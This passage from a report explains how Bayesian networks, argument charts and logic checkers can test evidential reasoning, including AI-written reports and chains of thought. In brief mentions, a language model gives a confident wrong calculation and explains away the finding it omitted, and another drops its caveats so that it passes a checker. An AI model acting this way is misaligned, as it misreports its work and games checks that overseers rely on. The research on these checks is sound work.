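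If the owner set the fire, the neighbour could report the van because it was there, or report it by mistake. The same is true if the owner is innocent, but with different probabilities:

- P(report | owner set the fire) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- P(report | owner did not) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio for guilt is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 7 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.41 to 1, so the probability of guilt rises from 12.5% to 29%. Someone who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would reason that an innocent owner faces such a report only 26% of the time, so the probability of guilt is 74%.

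The neighbour's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the van's presence, and the van's presence has a ratio of 9 for guilt. The report's ratio for guilt is only 2.85, which is lower than either and far below the 36 that multiplying them would give. The ratio for a chain of this kind can never exceed the smallest ratio in it, and is usually lower, because each step adds doubt. The neighbour may be wrong about the van, and even if the neighbour is right, the van may have been there for an innocent reason. A perfectly reliable neighbour would raise the ratio to 9 and the probability of guilt to 56%, which are the highest values that making the neighbour more reliable could produce.

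So an AI system that has good evidence for an intermediate claim can still have weak evidence for its conclusion. The neighbour's report makes it as likely as not that the van was there, and still leaves the owner more likely innocent than guilty. (The toll record would lower both figures.)

### How much is the accelerant residue worth?

Suppose investigators find residue after 90% of deliberate fires in buildings like this one. An analyst who overlooks the solvents might expect it after only 3% of accidental fires. The likelihood ratio for a deliberate fire is then 0.9/0.03 = 30. If accounting for the solvents raises the second probability to 45%, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.45 = 2. Someone who began with even odds would be 97% sure of a deliberate fire with the first ratio and 67% with the second.

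The two calculations use the same laboratory result and the same probability of finding residue after arson, and differ only in the probability of finding it under the rival explanation. An AI system could therefore report the laboratory's finding accurately and still make it look fifteen times as strong as it is.

Keppens's *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* examines a similar case in a published fire model. Investigators test for terpenes, compounds that occur in turpentine and in many woods. In the model, there is a 75% chance that the floor contains terpenes anyway, so the test comes back positive about 76% of the time under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is 1.006, which means a positive test barely favors one hypothesis over the other.

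In the warehouse case, even the ratio of 30 would apply only to the claim that somebody set the fire. If the owner is innocent, someone else may have set it, and the residue would then be just as likely as if the owner had. The residue's ratio for the owner's guilt must therefore be lower, and to calculate it, the analyst also needs the probability that someone else set the fire if the owner didn't.

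These calculations are short enough to do by hand, but larger networks need software. A language model isn't a safe substitute. Keppens asked GPT-5.4 to calculate a ratio from each of four small networks, 100 times each. Most of the answers were right, but on one network nearly half were about 390 when the correct answer was 18, because the model had left out an earlier finding. In such cases it might also explain why that finding made no difference. When Keppens supplied the correct results and asked the model only to explain them, the numerical errors disappeared.

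### Reusable parts

Many cases contain the same kinds of evidence, so analysts can build a network fragment once and reuse it. Dawid and colleagues did this for the knife evidence in the Kercher case. They built one fragment to represent whose knife caused a wound and used it for both of the victim's wounds. They represented testimony in separate fragments. One expert testified that the wounds were compatible with a single knife, and they suggested a probability of 0.9 for that testimony if there was only one knife and 0.2 if there wasn't.

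Modellers often add a variable for the source's accuracy to a testimony fragment, with its own arrow into the report. For the neighbour, this variable might be whether the street was light enough to tell one van from another. If it was too dark, the neighbour is as likely to report the van when it is absent as when it is present, so the report's likelihood ratio drops to 1. If two witnesses relied on the same street lamp, their reports can share one such variable, which shows their common source of error.

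Trace evidence has a standard structure too. Roberts and Aitken point out that a match in DNA, fibres, glass or shoe marks always raises the same questions. Did the offender leave the trace? Did the suspect leave it? Would it match the suspect's sample even if someone else left it? In their hypothetical example, a scientist compares a shoe mark from a crime scene with a suspect's shoe:

| Feature of the mark | Probability if the suspect's shoe made it | Probability if another shoe made it |
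|---|---|---|
| Matches in sole pattern and size | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| Partly matches in wear and damage | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The likelihood ratio for the claim that this shoe made the mark is (0.99 × 0.8)/(0.006 × 0.5) = 264. But there is only a 50% chance that the offender made the mark, and a 50% chance that the suspect, if guilty, was wearing those shoes, so the ratio for guilt is about a quarter as large, at 66. A report that gave 264 as the strength of the case against the suspect would be making an unsupported inference, because that figure applies only to whether the shoe made the mark.

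DNA analysts have taken this furthest. Mortera and Dawid describe network fragments for a person, a child's inheritance from two parents and a disputed father, which an analyst can join into a larger network. In one case the alleged father was unavailable, so the analysts used DNA from two of his brothers, another of his children and both children's mothers, and found a likelihood ratio of around 1,300 in favour of paternity. To allow for mutation, an analyst changes the inheritance fragment once, and the change applies wherever that fragment appears.

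Reusing fragments makes it easier to check AI reports in large numbers, because the checker only has to choose a fragment and fill in its tables. But the checker also adopts the fragment's assumptions, which may be wrong. For example, a standard fragment for accelerant residue that had no variable for solvents would give 30 every time.

### Objections to the probabilities

Nobody has measured how often this neighbour mistakes one van for another. Critics object that the numbers in a network are often guesses, and that calculating with them makes the guesses look more precise than they are. Dawid and colleagues admit to "a good deal of arbitrariness and subjectivity" in specifying such numbers, and they leave most of the tables in their own network empty.

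Roberts and Aitken reply that experts rely on impressions of this sort anyway, and that it is better to state them than to hide them behind the word "experience". That is true, but it shows only that the alternative is no better. It is more useful to vary the numbers and see whether the conclusion changes, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. In an American paternity case, *State v. Boyd*, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child genetically as the defendant did. The probability that the defendant was the father is above 90% for any prior above about 0.8%, so people could disagree widely about the prior and still agree that he was probably the father.

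The same approach works on the warehouse. With the stipulated prior, no assumption about the neighbour's reliability can raise the probability of guilt above 56%. The prior matters more, since someone who started at 50% would end at 74%. Even 74% is far less certain than the AI's flat statement that the owner burned the building down. For the residue, however, the answer depends heavily on one number, and the analysis shows which fact to check. A language model can supply these numbers as easily as a person can, and they need the same analysis.

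A different objection is that the two hypotheses chosen for a likelihood ratio may both be false. Suppose Fred and Bill rob a man, one of them hits him, and he dies. Evidence that the man had a heart attack six months earlier is equally likely under "Fred struck the fatal blow" and "Bill struck the fatal blow", so the ratio is 1. Yet the evidence makes both hypotheses less likely, because the blow may not have killed him.

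The same evidence can also look strong or weak depending on the rival hypothesis. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, describe a man accused of a stabbing in a park who had the victim's blood on his clothes. The blood would be powerful evidence of his guilt if the rival hypothesis were that he was never in the park. But he said he had watched someone else do it and that the victim had stumbled against him. Mortera and Thompson put the probability of the blood at 0.9 if he was the killer and 0.8 if he was a witness, a likelihood ratio of only 1.125.

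One remedy is to compare each hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. This prevents an analyst from choosing a convenient rival, but it makes the probability of the evidence under the alternative harder to estimate. "The owner did not set the fire" includes an electrical fault, a burglar and a jealous competitor, and the chance that the van was there differs for each. The analyst has to list the main possibilities, give each a weight and keep some weight for possibilities that nobody has thought of. A network can do this with a variable that has several values, including "something else", but any estimate of the probability of the evidence under "something else" will be vague. It often makes sense to compare a few specific accounts instead, provided that the report names them and doesn't turn the resulting odds into a probability of guilt.

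A likelihood ratio also has to compare the same two hypotheses throughout. At Barry George's trial for the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando, jurors heard that the particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket was unlikely to be there if he was innocent, but not how likely it was if he was guilty. An expert later put both figures at 1 in 100, which makes the ratio 1, and George won his appeal in 2007. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trial transcript shows the expert comparing different pairs of hypotheses at different times, so the ratio of 1 was meaningless too.

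The hardest objection is the reference class problem. A probability based on frequency depends on the group in which one counts, and any case belongs to many groups. The calculation in the shoe example partly relies on 3% of all shoes sold in the UK being size 11. The share must be higher among men's shoes, so if the offender was a man, the match is weaker evidence than it looked. For the warehouse, one could count fires in all warehouses, in warehouses whose owners had recently raised their insurance cover, or in warehouses that stored solvents. Each group would give a different prior, and narrower groups contain fewer fires to count.

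The rival hypothesis often determines the group in which a profile's rarity should be measured. In the park case, investigators found DNA from an unknown person at the scene, with a profile that was extremely rare in most populations but much more common among Samoans. The defendant had said that the killer was Samoan. The correct figure for the profile's rarity depends on who is supposed to have left it. Mortera and Thompson's network therefore treats a Samoan killer and a non-Samoan killer as separate possibilities.

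That doesn't help with the warehouse prior, where several groups are reasonable and no rule selects one. The best an analyst can do is use the most specific group that has enough data, try the others and say whether the answer changes. The same problem arises when the numbers are left out. The generalisation "People usually drive their own vans" is also a claim about frequency in some group, and it may be true of sole traders but false of firms with twenty employees.

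## How well have these methods worked for people?

Specialists have written a lot about how to use charts and networks, but much less about whether they improve people's reasoning. Much of the record consists of case studies in which experts in a method apply it to a well-known trial. Judges have also ruled on which methods experts may use in court, and a few research teams have run experiments. Case studies can show that a method is workable, and rulings can show that judges will accept it, but finding out whether it makes people more accurate requires testing it on a problem with a known answer.

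### Case studies of famous trials

Schum and Kadane studied the Sacco and Vanzetti case by working through more than 2,200 pages of trial transcript and many later books. Of their 395 items of evidence, 226 came from the trial and 169 emerged afterwards. They took the prosecutors' standpoint and drew a chart in 28 sections, each covering one issue. The prosecutors had to prove that someone killed the guard, that the killing happened during a payroll robbery, and that Sacco fired the shots with Vanzetti's help. The defence disputed only the last point.

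The study is most useful on overlapping evidence. Pelser, the witness who may have been under a workbench, said he saw Sacco at the scene. Wade, another prosecution witness, would say only that a man there "looked like" Sacco. Wade's statement adds something only to the extent that Pelser may have been wrong, because if Sacco was there, then so was a man who looked like him.

Schum and Kadane derived a formula for this. In an example with invented numbers, an innocent Sacco had a 10% chance of being at the scene, and if he wasn't there, there was a 10% chance that someone who looked like him was. Wade would report a man who looked like Sacco 80% of the time if one was there, whether Sacco or a lookalike, and 10% of the time if not. Wade's statement then has a likelihood ratio for Sacco's guilt of 3.4 if Pelser's word is worthless, 1.7 if Pelser is as reliable as Wade, and 1 if Pelser is never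 wrong.

Schum's account includes no verdict on guilt, and one would be hard to check because people still argue about whether the two men did it. Schum says no statistics could support the study's probabilities, because the events happened only once. He and Kadane relied instead on what they knew about each witness, then varied the probabilities to see what people with different views of the witnesses should conclude. They and a historian of the case also separately put odds on the force of the evidence. Dawid and colleagues, including Kadane, still call it an open question whether and how to use probabilities with Wigmore charts.

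The Kercher study compared methods on a smaller body of evidence. Meredith Kercher, a British student, was murdered in Perugia in 2007. Italian courts convicted Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito, acquitted them, convicted them again and cleared them in 2015. Dawid and colleagues split into three teams, which worked from the same list of about fifty items from the first trial, all about a kitchen knife from Sollecito's flat. One team drew Wigmore charts and another built a Bayesian network. The third drew a chain event graph, in which each path from start to finish is one possible course of events, such as an attacker using this knife, washing it and putting it back in the drawer.

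The charting team decided that 20 of the items had no bearing on whether the knife fitted the wounds. One was that Knox had worried when she heard there was blood on the knife. The court had treated her worry as evidence that the knife might be the murder weapon, but a police inspector had lied to her about the blood, and tests of the blade had found starch. Making the chart helps because someone has to ask what Knox's worry could show about the knife, but the chart couldn't have revealed the lie to anyone who didn't already know about it.

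The teams disagreed about what was relevant. One expert testified that he could not say whether one person or several committed the crime. The charting team classed this testimony as irrelevant, while the network team treated it as evidence about whether the attacker used a single knife. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the three graphs make slightly different arguments, and expect that other people would have drawn different ones.

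Eight researchers who know the methods well judged that charts suit lawyers, networks suit forensic scientists and chain event graphs suit the police. This is plausible, since lawyers deal in arguments and detectives have to work out the order of events, but the researchers didn't try the graphs out on people in any of these professions.

Researchers have also compared approaches in a series of papers on a Dutch murder, the Simonshaven case. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case Using Bayesian Networks* (2019) describes a network whose arrows and probabilities came from subjective judgement. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen complain that the 2019 paper hardly explains what its variables mean, which makes the network difficult to interpret even for readers with technical training. Without those explanations, readers also can't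 easily challenge the network.

### Do two analysts build the same network?

Hampson and van Leeuwen tried this on themselves. An outside expert chose a Dutch appeal verdict that neither had seen, about the armed robbery of a supermarket in 2021. The conviction relied on many weak pieces of evidence and no strong ones. Each analyst read the verdict and drew a network alone, then filled in the probabilities before they compared results.

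| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Variables before adding probabilities | 23 | 52 |
| Hypotheses | 5 | 16 |
| Items of evidence | 13 | 28 |
| Variables about reliability | 5 | 8 |
| Arrows | 29 | 57 |

The difference arose partly because the first analyst used free software that limits the size of a network, and so had to leave some evidence out. The analysts also used different methods, one assembling standard fragments and the other building the network around the story of the robbery. Both thought their network followed the court's logic, but neither thought it was complete.

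The study also asked the analysts about faults in the verdict. Neither identified a probabilistic fallacy, but both noticed unsupported leaps. The first thought that the court had matched the defendant's car to the one on camera, and his gun to the robber's, without enough evidence. The second objected that the court took the man in the shop and the man near the car to be the same person, and hadn't considered another explanation for the phone-mast data. When asked whether building the network had exposed any ignored alternatives, the first analyst said no and the second said yes.

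Both analysts changed their networks when they added the probabilities. While filling in a table, the first realised that the network needed a variable for whether the robber's gun was gold. This analyst also deleted an arrow between two eyewitnesses, which amounts to deciding that their statements are independent. The second analyst replaced or reworded 18 of the 52 variables. Both said they saw these problems because they had to supply numbers, not just because they spent longer on the case. This is a good reason to ask for numbers even when they are guesses.

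No third person read the verdict carefully without building a network and listed its weak points, so the study can't show that the networks were what revealed the leaps. The analysts were also the study's authors, and they had only the verdict, so some apparent leaps may have had support in the case file. Hampson and van Leeuwen did not test whether two analysts end up with similar probabilities and leave that to later work, which is an important gap for a method meant to check other people's reasoning.

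### What have courts accepted?

English judges objected to formulas for jurors in *Adams* and, on a strict reading of *R v T*, to likelihood ratios outside a few fields. Dutch courts have had to rule on a more ambitious method, the Bayesian analysis of an entire criminal case. The Netherlands appears to be the only country with case law on this, according to *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (Mackor, 2025).

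Dutch judges are used to likelihood ratios for single items of evidence. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) has reported its findings this way since about 2005, often in words. If the institute writes that a shoe mark is "much more likely" under one hypothesis than another, it means between 100 and 10,000 times more likely. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch said there was consensus on this use of the method.

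Whole-case analyses have had no such success. In 2015 the prosecution submitted one to the Court of Appeal in The Hague, which was reviewing the convictions of six people from Breda. The court set it aside because experts disagreed about which findings to include and how to estimate the probabilities. The following year a district court rejected an expert's calculation for the defence that seemed to show the defendant was probably innocent. The judges said they would have chosen and weighed the evidence differently from the expert.

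Some of the courts' reasons were mistaken. In the 2018 appeal of the defence case, the judges said that the Bayesian method assumes all items of evidence are independent, given the hypotheses. Mackor points out that this is true only of a simplified version, and that handling dependent evidence is one of the method's strengths. But the court in The Hague's concern about disagreement between experts was reasonable. Forensic scientists agree on the mathematics, but two experts can apply it correctly and get different answers from different inputs. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt* that there isn't even an accepted way to choose the prior probability of guilt. Mackor thinks the courts were right to reject these reports, but for a different reason: an expert who selects and weighs all the evidence is doing the judge's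 job.

Experts can also make mistakes in the analysis itself, even when they use a method that is supposed to prevent them. Henry Prakken, whose work on argument schemes came up earlier, was the opposing expert in two cases in which Frans Alkemade had written a Bayesian report. Mackor says that Prakken pointed out errors of probabilistic reasoning in both reports, and that in one case the court disregarded the report because of his objections. The reports were at least explicit enough for another expert to identify the errors.

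None of this shows whether Dutch verdicts have become more accurate since the NFI adopted likelihood ratios. Mackor cites research showing that judges regularly misunderstand reports that use them, and examples of the prosecutor's fallacy in Dutch rulings. Judges may therefore accept a correct report and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The NFI also uses Bayesian networks for forensic findings. Van Leeuwen, Scheffers and Verheij's summary of a 2025 workshop, *AI for Evidential Reasoning*, reports that NFI practitioner Marouschka Vink presented template networks as a way for different experts to build networks consistently. Templates should reduce disagreement between analysts.

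Mackor wants judges to reach a view in the usual way first, then build a network themselves with a forensic adviser and see whether its result agrees with their view. Time could be a problem. Hampson and van Leeuwen's second analyst needed about 5.5 hours just to read the verdict and draw the structure. After talking to legal professionals, Hampson and van Leeuwen suspect that this is too long for judges deliberating on a case.

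### Experiments with a known answer

In most criminal cases, nobody learns for certain whether the verdict was right, so if a network gives an 80% probability of guilt, there is usually nothing to compare it with. Agreement between analysts is a poor substitute because two people can make the same mistake. Researchers who want to measure accuracy therefore have to invent cases in which they know the answer.

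The largest set of such experiments concerns BARD, a program that helps beginners build Bayesian networks. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid for BARD as part of a search for software to help analysts avoid errors like those in the reports on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version for individuals on 59 people. Each person worked through three problems, with two and a half hours for each problem. The 29 people who used the program earned 48% of the marks on average, and the 30 who had only general advice on probability and a blank document earned 32%. On the questions stated explicitly in the problems, the two groups scored 48% and 20%.

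The researchers expressed these gaps as Glass's delta, the difference between the two averages divided by the control group's standard deviation. It was 0.85 for the total score and 1.62 for the explicit questions, which are both large effects. Even so, people who used the program scored less than half of the marks.

The comparison wasn't quite fair. The network group trained for three and a half hours and the control group for one and a half, because the network group had more material to cover. People also joined a group according to the dates they signed up for, which is weaker than random assignment. Two people marked each answer, and their agreement was fairly good for the network group (a reliability of 0.79) and lower for the control group (0.64). These figures measure agreement about how good an answer was, not whether two people given the same problem would build the same network.

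Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the full system in *Individuals vs. BARD*. Small teams build a network together online, guided by a facilitator. Team members exchange views anonymously and revise their answers (the Delphi method). The researchers randomly assigned 256 people to work either in one of 25 teams or alone with ordinary office software, with 58 working alone. Everyone tackled three problems over five weeks. The teams did better on all three, with effect sizes (Glass's delta) between 1.4 and 2.2.

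These are very large effects, but the teams had a network, colleagues, special training and a report template, while the people in the control group had none of these. A team of seven might do better than one person even without a network. Korb and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these contributions. In their earlier work, even minimal Delphi-style discussion improved the networks that individuals drew, with effects of 0.5 to 1.3. A comparison with teams that had everything except the network would have shown how much the network contributed.

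The sponsor had planned a larger test of BARD and three rival systems, using volunteers who received little or no pay. So many volunteers dropped out, whichever system they were using, that the testers ended it early without any useful data. People may not keep up the effort of careful reasoning without proper pay, which Korb and colleagues did give their participants.

Two of the problems in Korb and colleagues' experiment resemble difficulties in the warehouse case. One involves explaining away, as when solvents in the building account for the residue. The other involves dependent evidence, such as a second medical test that tends to go wrong for the same reasons as the first. In separate experiments, the same group had found that people handle both badly and struggle to combine dependent evidence even with exact figures.

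The main limitation is that the problems stated the probabilities, so that there would be a correct answer nobody could dispute. That is like telling someone investigating the warehouse fire exactly how often the neighbour mistakes one van for another. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which combines numbers accurately but doesn't check whether they are right. Their results are good evidence that people calculate better with a network when they have the numbers, but an analyst with a real case has to find the numbers first.

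The participants also solved problems from scratch rather than looking for faults in a finished argument, which is what someone checking an AI's report has to do. A person might become much better at working out probabilities and still fail to notice that a report leaves out a toll record. Mackor mentions a study by Christian Dahlman of whether training in Bayesian reasoning helps lawyers recognise fallacies. Recognising fallacies is closer to checking a report, but the study tests training in general, not whether drawing a chart or network of a particular argument exposes its faults.

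### Simulated crimes

A simulation is closer to a criminal case, and researchers still know what happened in it. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023), in *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*, simulated a town square in Groningen where an old person carries a valuable object and a young person may try to steal it. The object can also fall by accident, or nothing may happen. The four possible items of evidence are a psychological report on the young person, camera footage of the two people together, camera footage of the theft, and the object's disappearance.

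They ran the simulation 10,000 times and counted how often each outcome occurred with each combination of evidence. Then they compared these frequencies with the probabilities from a network they had drawn by hand, following a published method. For further comparison, they had an algorithm learn a network from the data.

Error here is the distance between the network's three probabilities and the true frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match and about 1.41 is the worst possible. For combinations of evidence that could occur, the average error was 0.025 for the hand-drawn network and 0.021 for the algorithm's. So a person who draws a network by this method can represent a simple crime almost as well as an algorithm with access to all the data.

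The probabilities in the hand-drawn network came from the simulation, but a real crime can't be rerun 10,000 times to get them. To imitate a human expert's estimates, the researchers rounded every probability to one of seven values, such as 0.25 for "uncertain" and 0.75 for "expected". The distance rose to 0.074, which is roughly the error of saying that theft is 95% likely and an accident 5% likely when the true figures are 90% and 10%. This result is encouraging, but it may understate the error of real experts, whose guesses can be much further from the right number than a rounded value is.

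Some combinations of evidence can't occur in the simulation, such as a camera recording the theft when the owner still has the object. Unexpectedly, the rounded network correctly treated this combination as impossible, because rounding had turned a probability of 0.0004 into zero. The unrounded network's conclusion was that the owner had dropped the object. If two records in a real file contradict each other in this way, an analyst needs to know that one of them must be wrong, and a network with very small probabilities in place of zeros can hide the contradiction.

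The simulation also shows that a good method can't make up for weak evidence. In runs where the object was gone, the psychological report pointed to the young person and no camera had recorded a theft, the young person had stolen it about 90% of the time. In the rest, the owner had dropped it, so even a perfect network would have to leave about a 10% chance that there was no theft.

All of this assumes that the analyst has thought of every possible outcome. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) used another simulation to compare four ways of building a network, with and without some of the scenarios missing. All four did well when the network covered everything that could have happened. When it didn't, some gave probabilities that differed from the true frequencies. The method that defined each scenario as a combination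 of events did well in both conditions, so how much a missing scenario distorts the results depends partly on how the analyst builds the network.

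## Can the methods detect unsupported leaps in AI reasoning?

Hampson and van Leeuwen each noticed leaps in a Dutch verdict while drawing networks by hand, but the work took them hours. Researchers have since tried to give similar work to programs. Most of them check a language model's "chain of thought", which is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer, though the same check could apply to a finished report. It has four parts:

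1. Split the reasoning into steps that each make one claim.
2. For each step, list the earlier statements it uses.
3. Test whether the step follows from those statements alone.
4. If it doesn't, write down the premise that someone would have to add.

The analyst built the key list for the warehouse fire in a similar way. The word "alone" matters because a reader who can see the whole argument can easily fill a gap from elsewhere without noticing.

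### Testing a step against its own premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether hiding the rest of the argument helps a language model find mistakes in a step. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be if any one were removed. The model identifies the premises, then checks the step alone for calculation mistakes and the step with its premises for logical mistakes.

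Finally, a program follows the links through the whole solution and marks every step that is sound in itself but relies on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call such a step an accumulation error. If the neighbour mistook another van for the owner's, every sound inference the warehouse report draws from the van's presence is an accumulation error.

Finding the premises was the easier part. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, found about 97% of them when the researchers asked for all of a step's premises at once. Between 19% and 30% of the premises it listed were unnecessary, but an extra premise does little harm, whereas a missing one can make a sound step look like a leap. Asking about each earlier step separately took more computation and made the lists less precise, because the models included statements that the step relied on only indirectly. (These were short solutions, and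 charting a whole document is harder.)

The test problems came from four collections of school and competition mathematics. A small model wrote the solutions, and for each collection the researchers kept 50 with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled every step as correct or faulty. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in five.

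The table gives the share of steps that two models classified correctly in the school problems with wrong answers.

| Kind of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Contains an error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Relies on an earlier error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

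When shown the whole solution, both models accepted too many faulty steps. Showing them only a step's premises helped most with steps that rely on an earlier error, probably in part because a program, rather than the model, then traces those errors through the links between steps.

Checking steps against their premises instead of the full solution also produces more false alarms. The smallest Llama model rejected 35% of the steps in correct solutions to school problems, up from 8%. On competition problems, it did worse overall with the premises than with the full solution. Larger models lost much less, which suggests that current models would lose less still, but results from 2024 can't establish how large the benefit is today.

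The researchers also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions. Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified 86% of the steps in those solutions, compared with 75% in solutions that were wrong to begin with. Testing a checker on planted errors can therefore overstate its accuracy on naturally occurring ones.

### Translating steps into logic

In that experiment a language model still decided whether each step followed. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, give that decision to Z3, a program that tests logical formulas. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things, their properties and what is true of all or some of them. Z3 then compares the formula with everything established so far:

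- If the earlier formulas entail the step, it passes.
- If they contradict the step, the system reports a contradiction.
- If they do neither, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. It translates that premise, and Z3 tests the step again. A step that still doesn't follow is "ungrounded".

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about welfare benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the source document grants benefits to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. The model's reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". That follows from his year of birth only with the added premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, which the system supplies.

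The example also shows how a translation can lose information. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the added premise would contradict it. But the premise only limits his age to 18 or less, so he could still be 15. Given that formula, Z3 should find the claim unsupported, not contradictory. Someone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, but the formula includes only the upper limit.

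They tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Questions | Chains that passed with no premises added | Chains that passed with premises added | Correct answers among chains that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 logic puzzles | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| 340 biomedical questions | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| 367 questions on US tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

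On the logic puzzles, passing was a good sign that the answer was right. On the biomedical questions it meant little, because only about 86 chains passed, and they had just two or three more correct answers than expected at the general rate. Failing was even less informative. On tax law, 85% of the chains failed, yet 80% of the answers were correct. Some of the failed chains may have reached a correct answer by bad reasoning, but the pass rates don't show how many contained a real leap.

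At least one method detected an unsupported leap. While solving a puzzle about animals, the model stated that no animal ate any other except for one pair, which the puzzle doesn't say. The model's final answer was correct, so checking it against an answer key would have missed the leap. Z3 couldn't derive the claim, the system marked it as ungrounded, and the model rewrote its reasoning without it.

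Some steps can't be translated into a formula at all. In a tax question about an American employer, the model remarked that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The system couldn't express "might" as a formula and rejected the step. When the researchers showed the model this failure, it deleted the remark and passed. That may have been harmless here, but a careful report on evidence needs words like "might" and "probably". A model that revises its work to satisfy such a checker could remove its caveats, and so create the kind of unsupported leap the checker is meant to find.

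The results after revision are a reason to worry, because the models' reasoning passed the checker much more often but their answers were hardly any more accurate. On the logic puzzles, feedback from the checker raised the pass rate from 45% to 60%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets of questions, the pass rate also rose, but accuracy improved by less than two points.

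### What a failed check can mean

In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) applied the same kind of checker to human reasoning. They used logic puzzles for which people had written out their reasoning and cited the premises behind each step. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps, and Z3 tested them.

The 386 pieces of reasoning contained 1,514 steps. Of these, 143 (9.4%) had no usable translation, mostly because the puzzle's formal vocabulary had no terms for what the writer had said. Another 66 had structural faults, such as citing an earlier step that was missing from the data. Z3 tested the remaining 1,305, and 230 of them didn't follow from the premises they cited.

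Ansari and Liza retested the 230 failed steps, 18% of the total, against all the premises in the puzzle, and 191 passed. Most of the failures therefore came from incomplete citations rather than unsupported leaps. For example, one writer concluded that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, but cited the premise about the man's memberships without the one that calls him a German politician.

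They examined the other 39 by hand. The writer had reasoned badly in 21, the translation was wrong in 11, and the puzzle's own formulas were wrong in 7. Overall, only about one failure in eleven was a claim that the puzzle didn't support. In one of these, the writer started from the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and a work from the 12th century, and inferred that it was neither, although the premise rules out only the combination.

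A pass can be wrong too. Ansari and Liza read 50 of the steps that had passed and judged 46 of the translations faithful. The conditions were favourable because the puzzles are short and people had already translated the premises. The researchers had also excluded puzzles with faulty formulas, including 354 of the 763 with readable formulas, because their premises didn't entail the official answer. A report on a warehouse fire would be much harder to translate.

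Before calling a failed step a leap, a checker should therefore look for the missing support elsewhere in the source material and compare the translation with the original sentence.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the translation problem by using logic and arithmetic only where they fit. A program runs the calculations and checks that each step relies only on earlier ones. A language model judges the remaining inferences one at a time, given the stated premises and the rule cited for the step. Beforehand, a language model lists the facts and constraints in the question without seeing the reasoning, since it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates.

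VeryTrace detected 90% of the labelled errors in a set of school mathematics, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. But the program's share of the checking varies with the subject. It handled 81% of the checks on calculation steps in competition mathematics, and 3% in a task about working out family relationships from short stories. A report on evidence is much more like the stories, so checking it step by step mostly means asking a language model to judge one inference at a time. That may still be useful, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that models judge a step better when they see only its premises. On the family stories, however, VeryTrace with its strongest model (70.0%) did no better than a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer (70.3%).

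### From the van to its owner

Entailment is the wrong standard for most evidence. For example, one step in the warehouse report goes from "the van was at the warehouse at 23:00" to "the owner was at the warehouse at 23:00". The premise doesn't entail the conclusion, so the checker has to add something.

| Added premise | Does the step now follow? | Is the premise acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| If the van was there, the owner was there. | Yes | No, because it only restates the step. |
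| Owners are always with their vans. | Yes | No, because it is false. |
| People usually drive their own vans. | Only as a probability | Yes, unless something about this owner suggests otherwise. |
| Nobody but the owner drove the van that night. | Almost, but the owner could have parked it and left. | Nobody knows without more evidence. |

A program can make any step valid by adding the rule "if the premise is true, so is the conclusion", so passing the logical test doesn't show that the evidence supports the conclusion until someone has checked what the program added. A sensible reader would accept the rule that people usually drive their own vans, but that rule doesn't make the step valid.

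The remedy is to weaken the conclusion to "the owner was probably there" and allow exceptions to the rule. The checker can then ask critical questions like those Prakken describes, such as whether the owner's staff share the van. The claim that nobody else drove the van is worth writing down even without evidence, because an investigator can then see the need to find out who had the keys.

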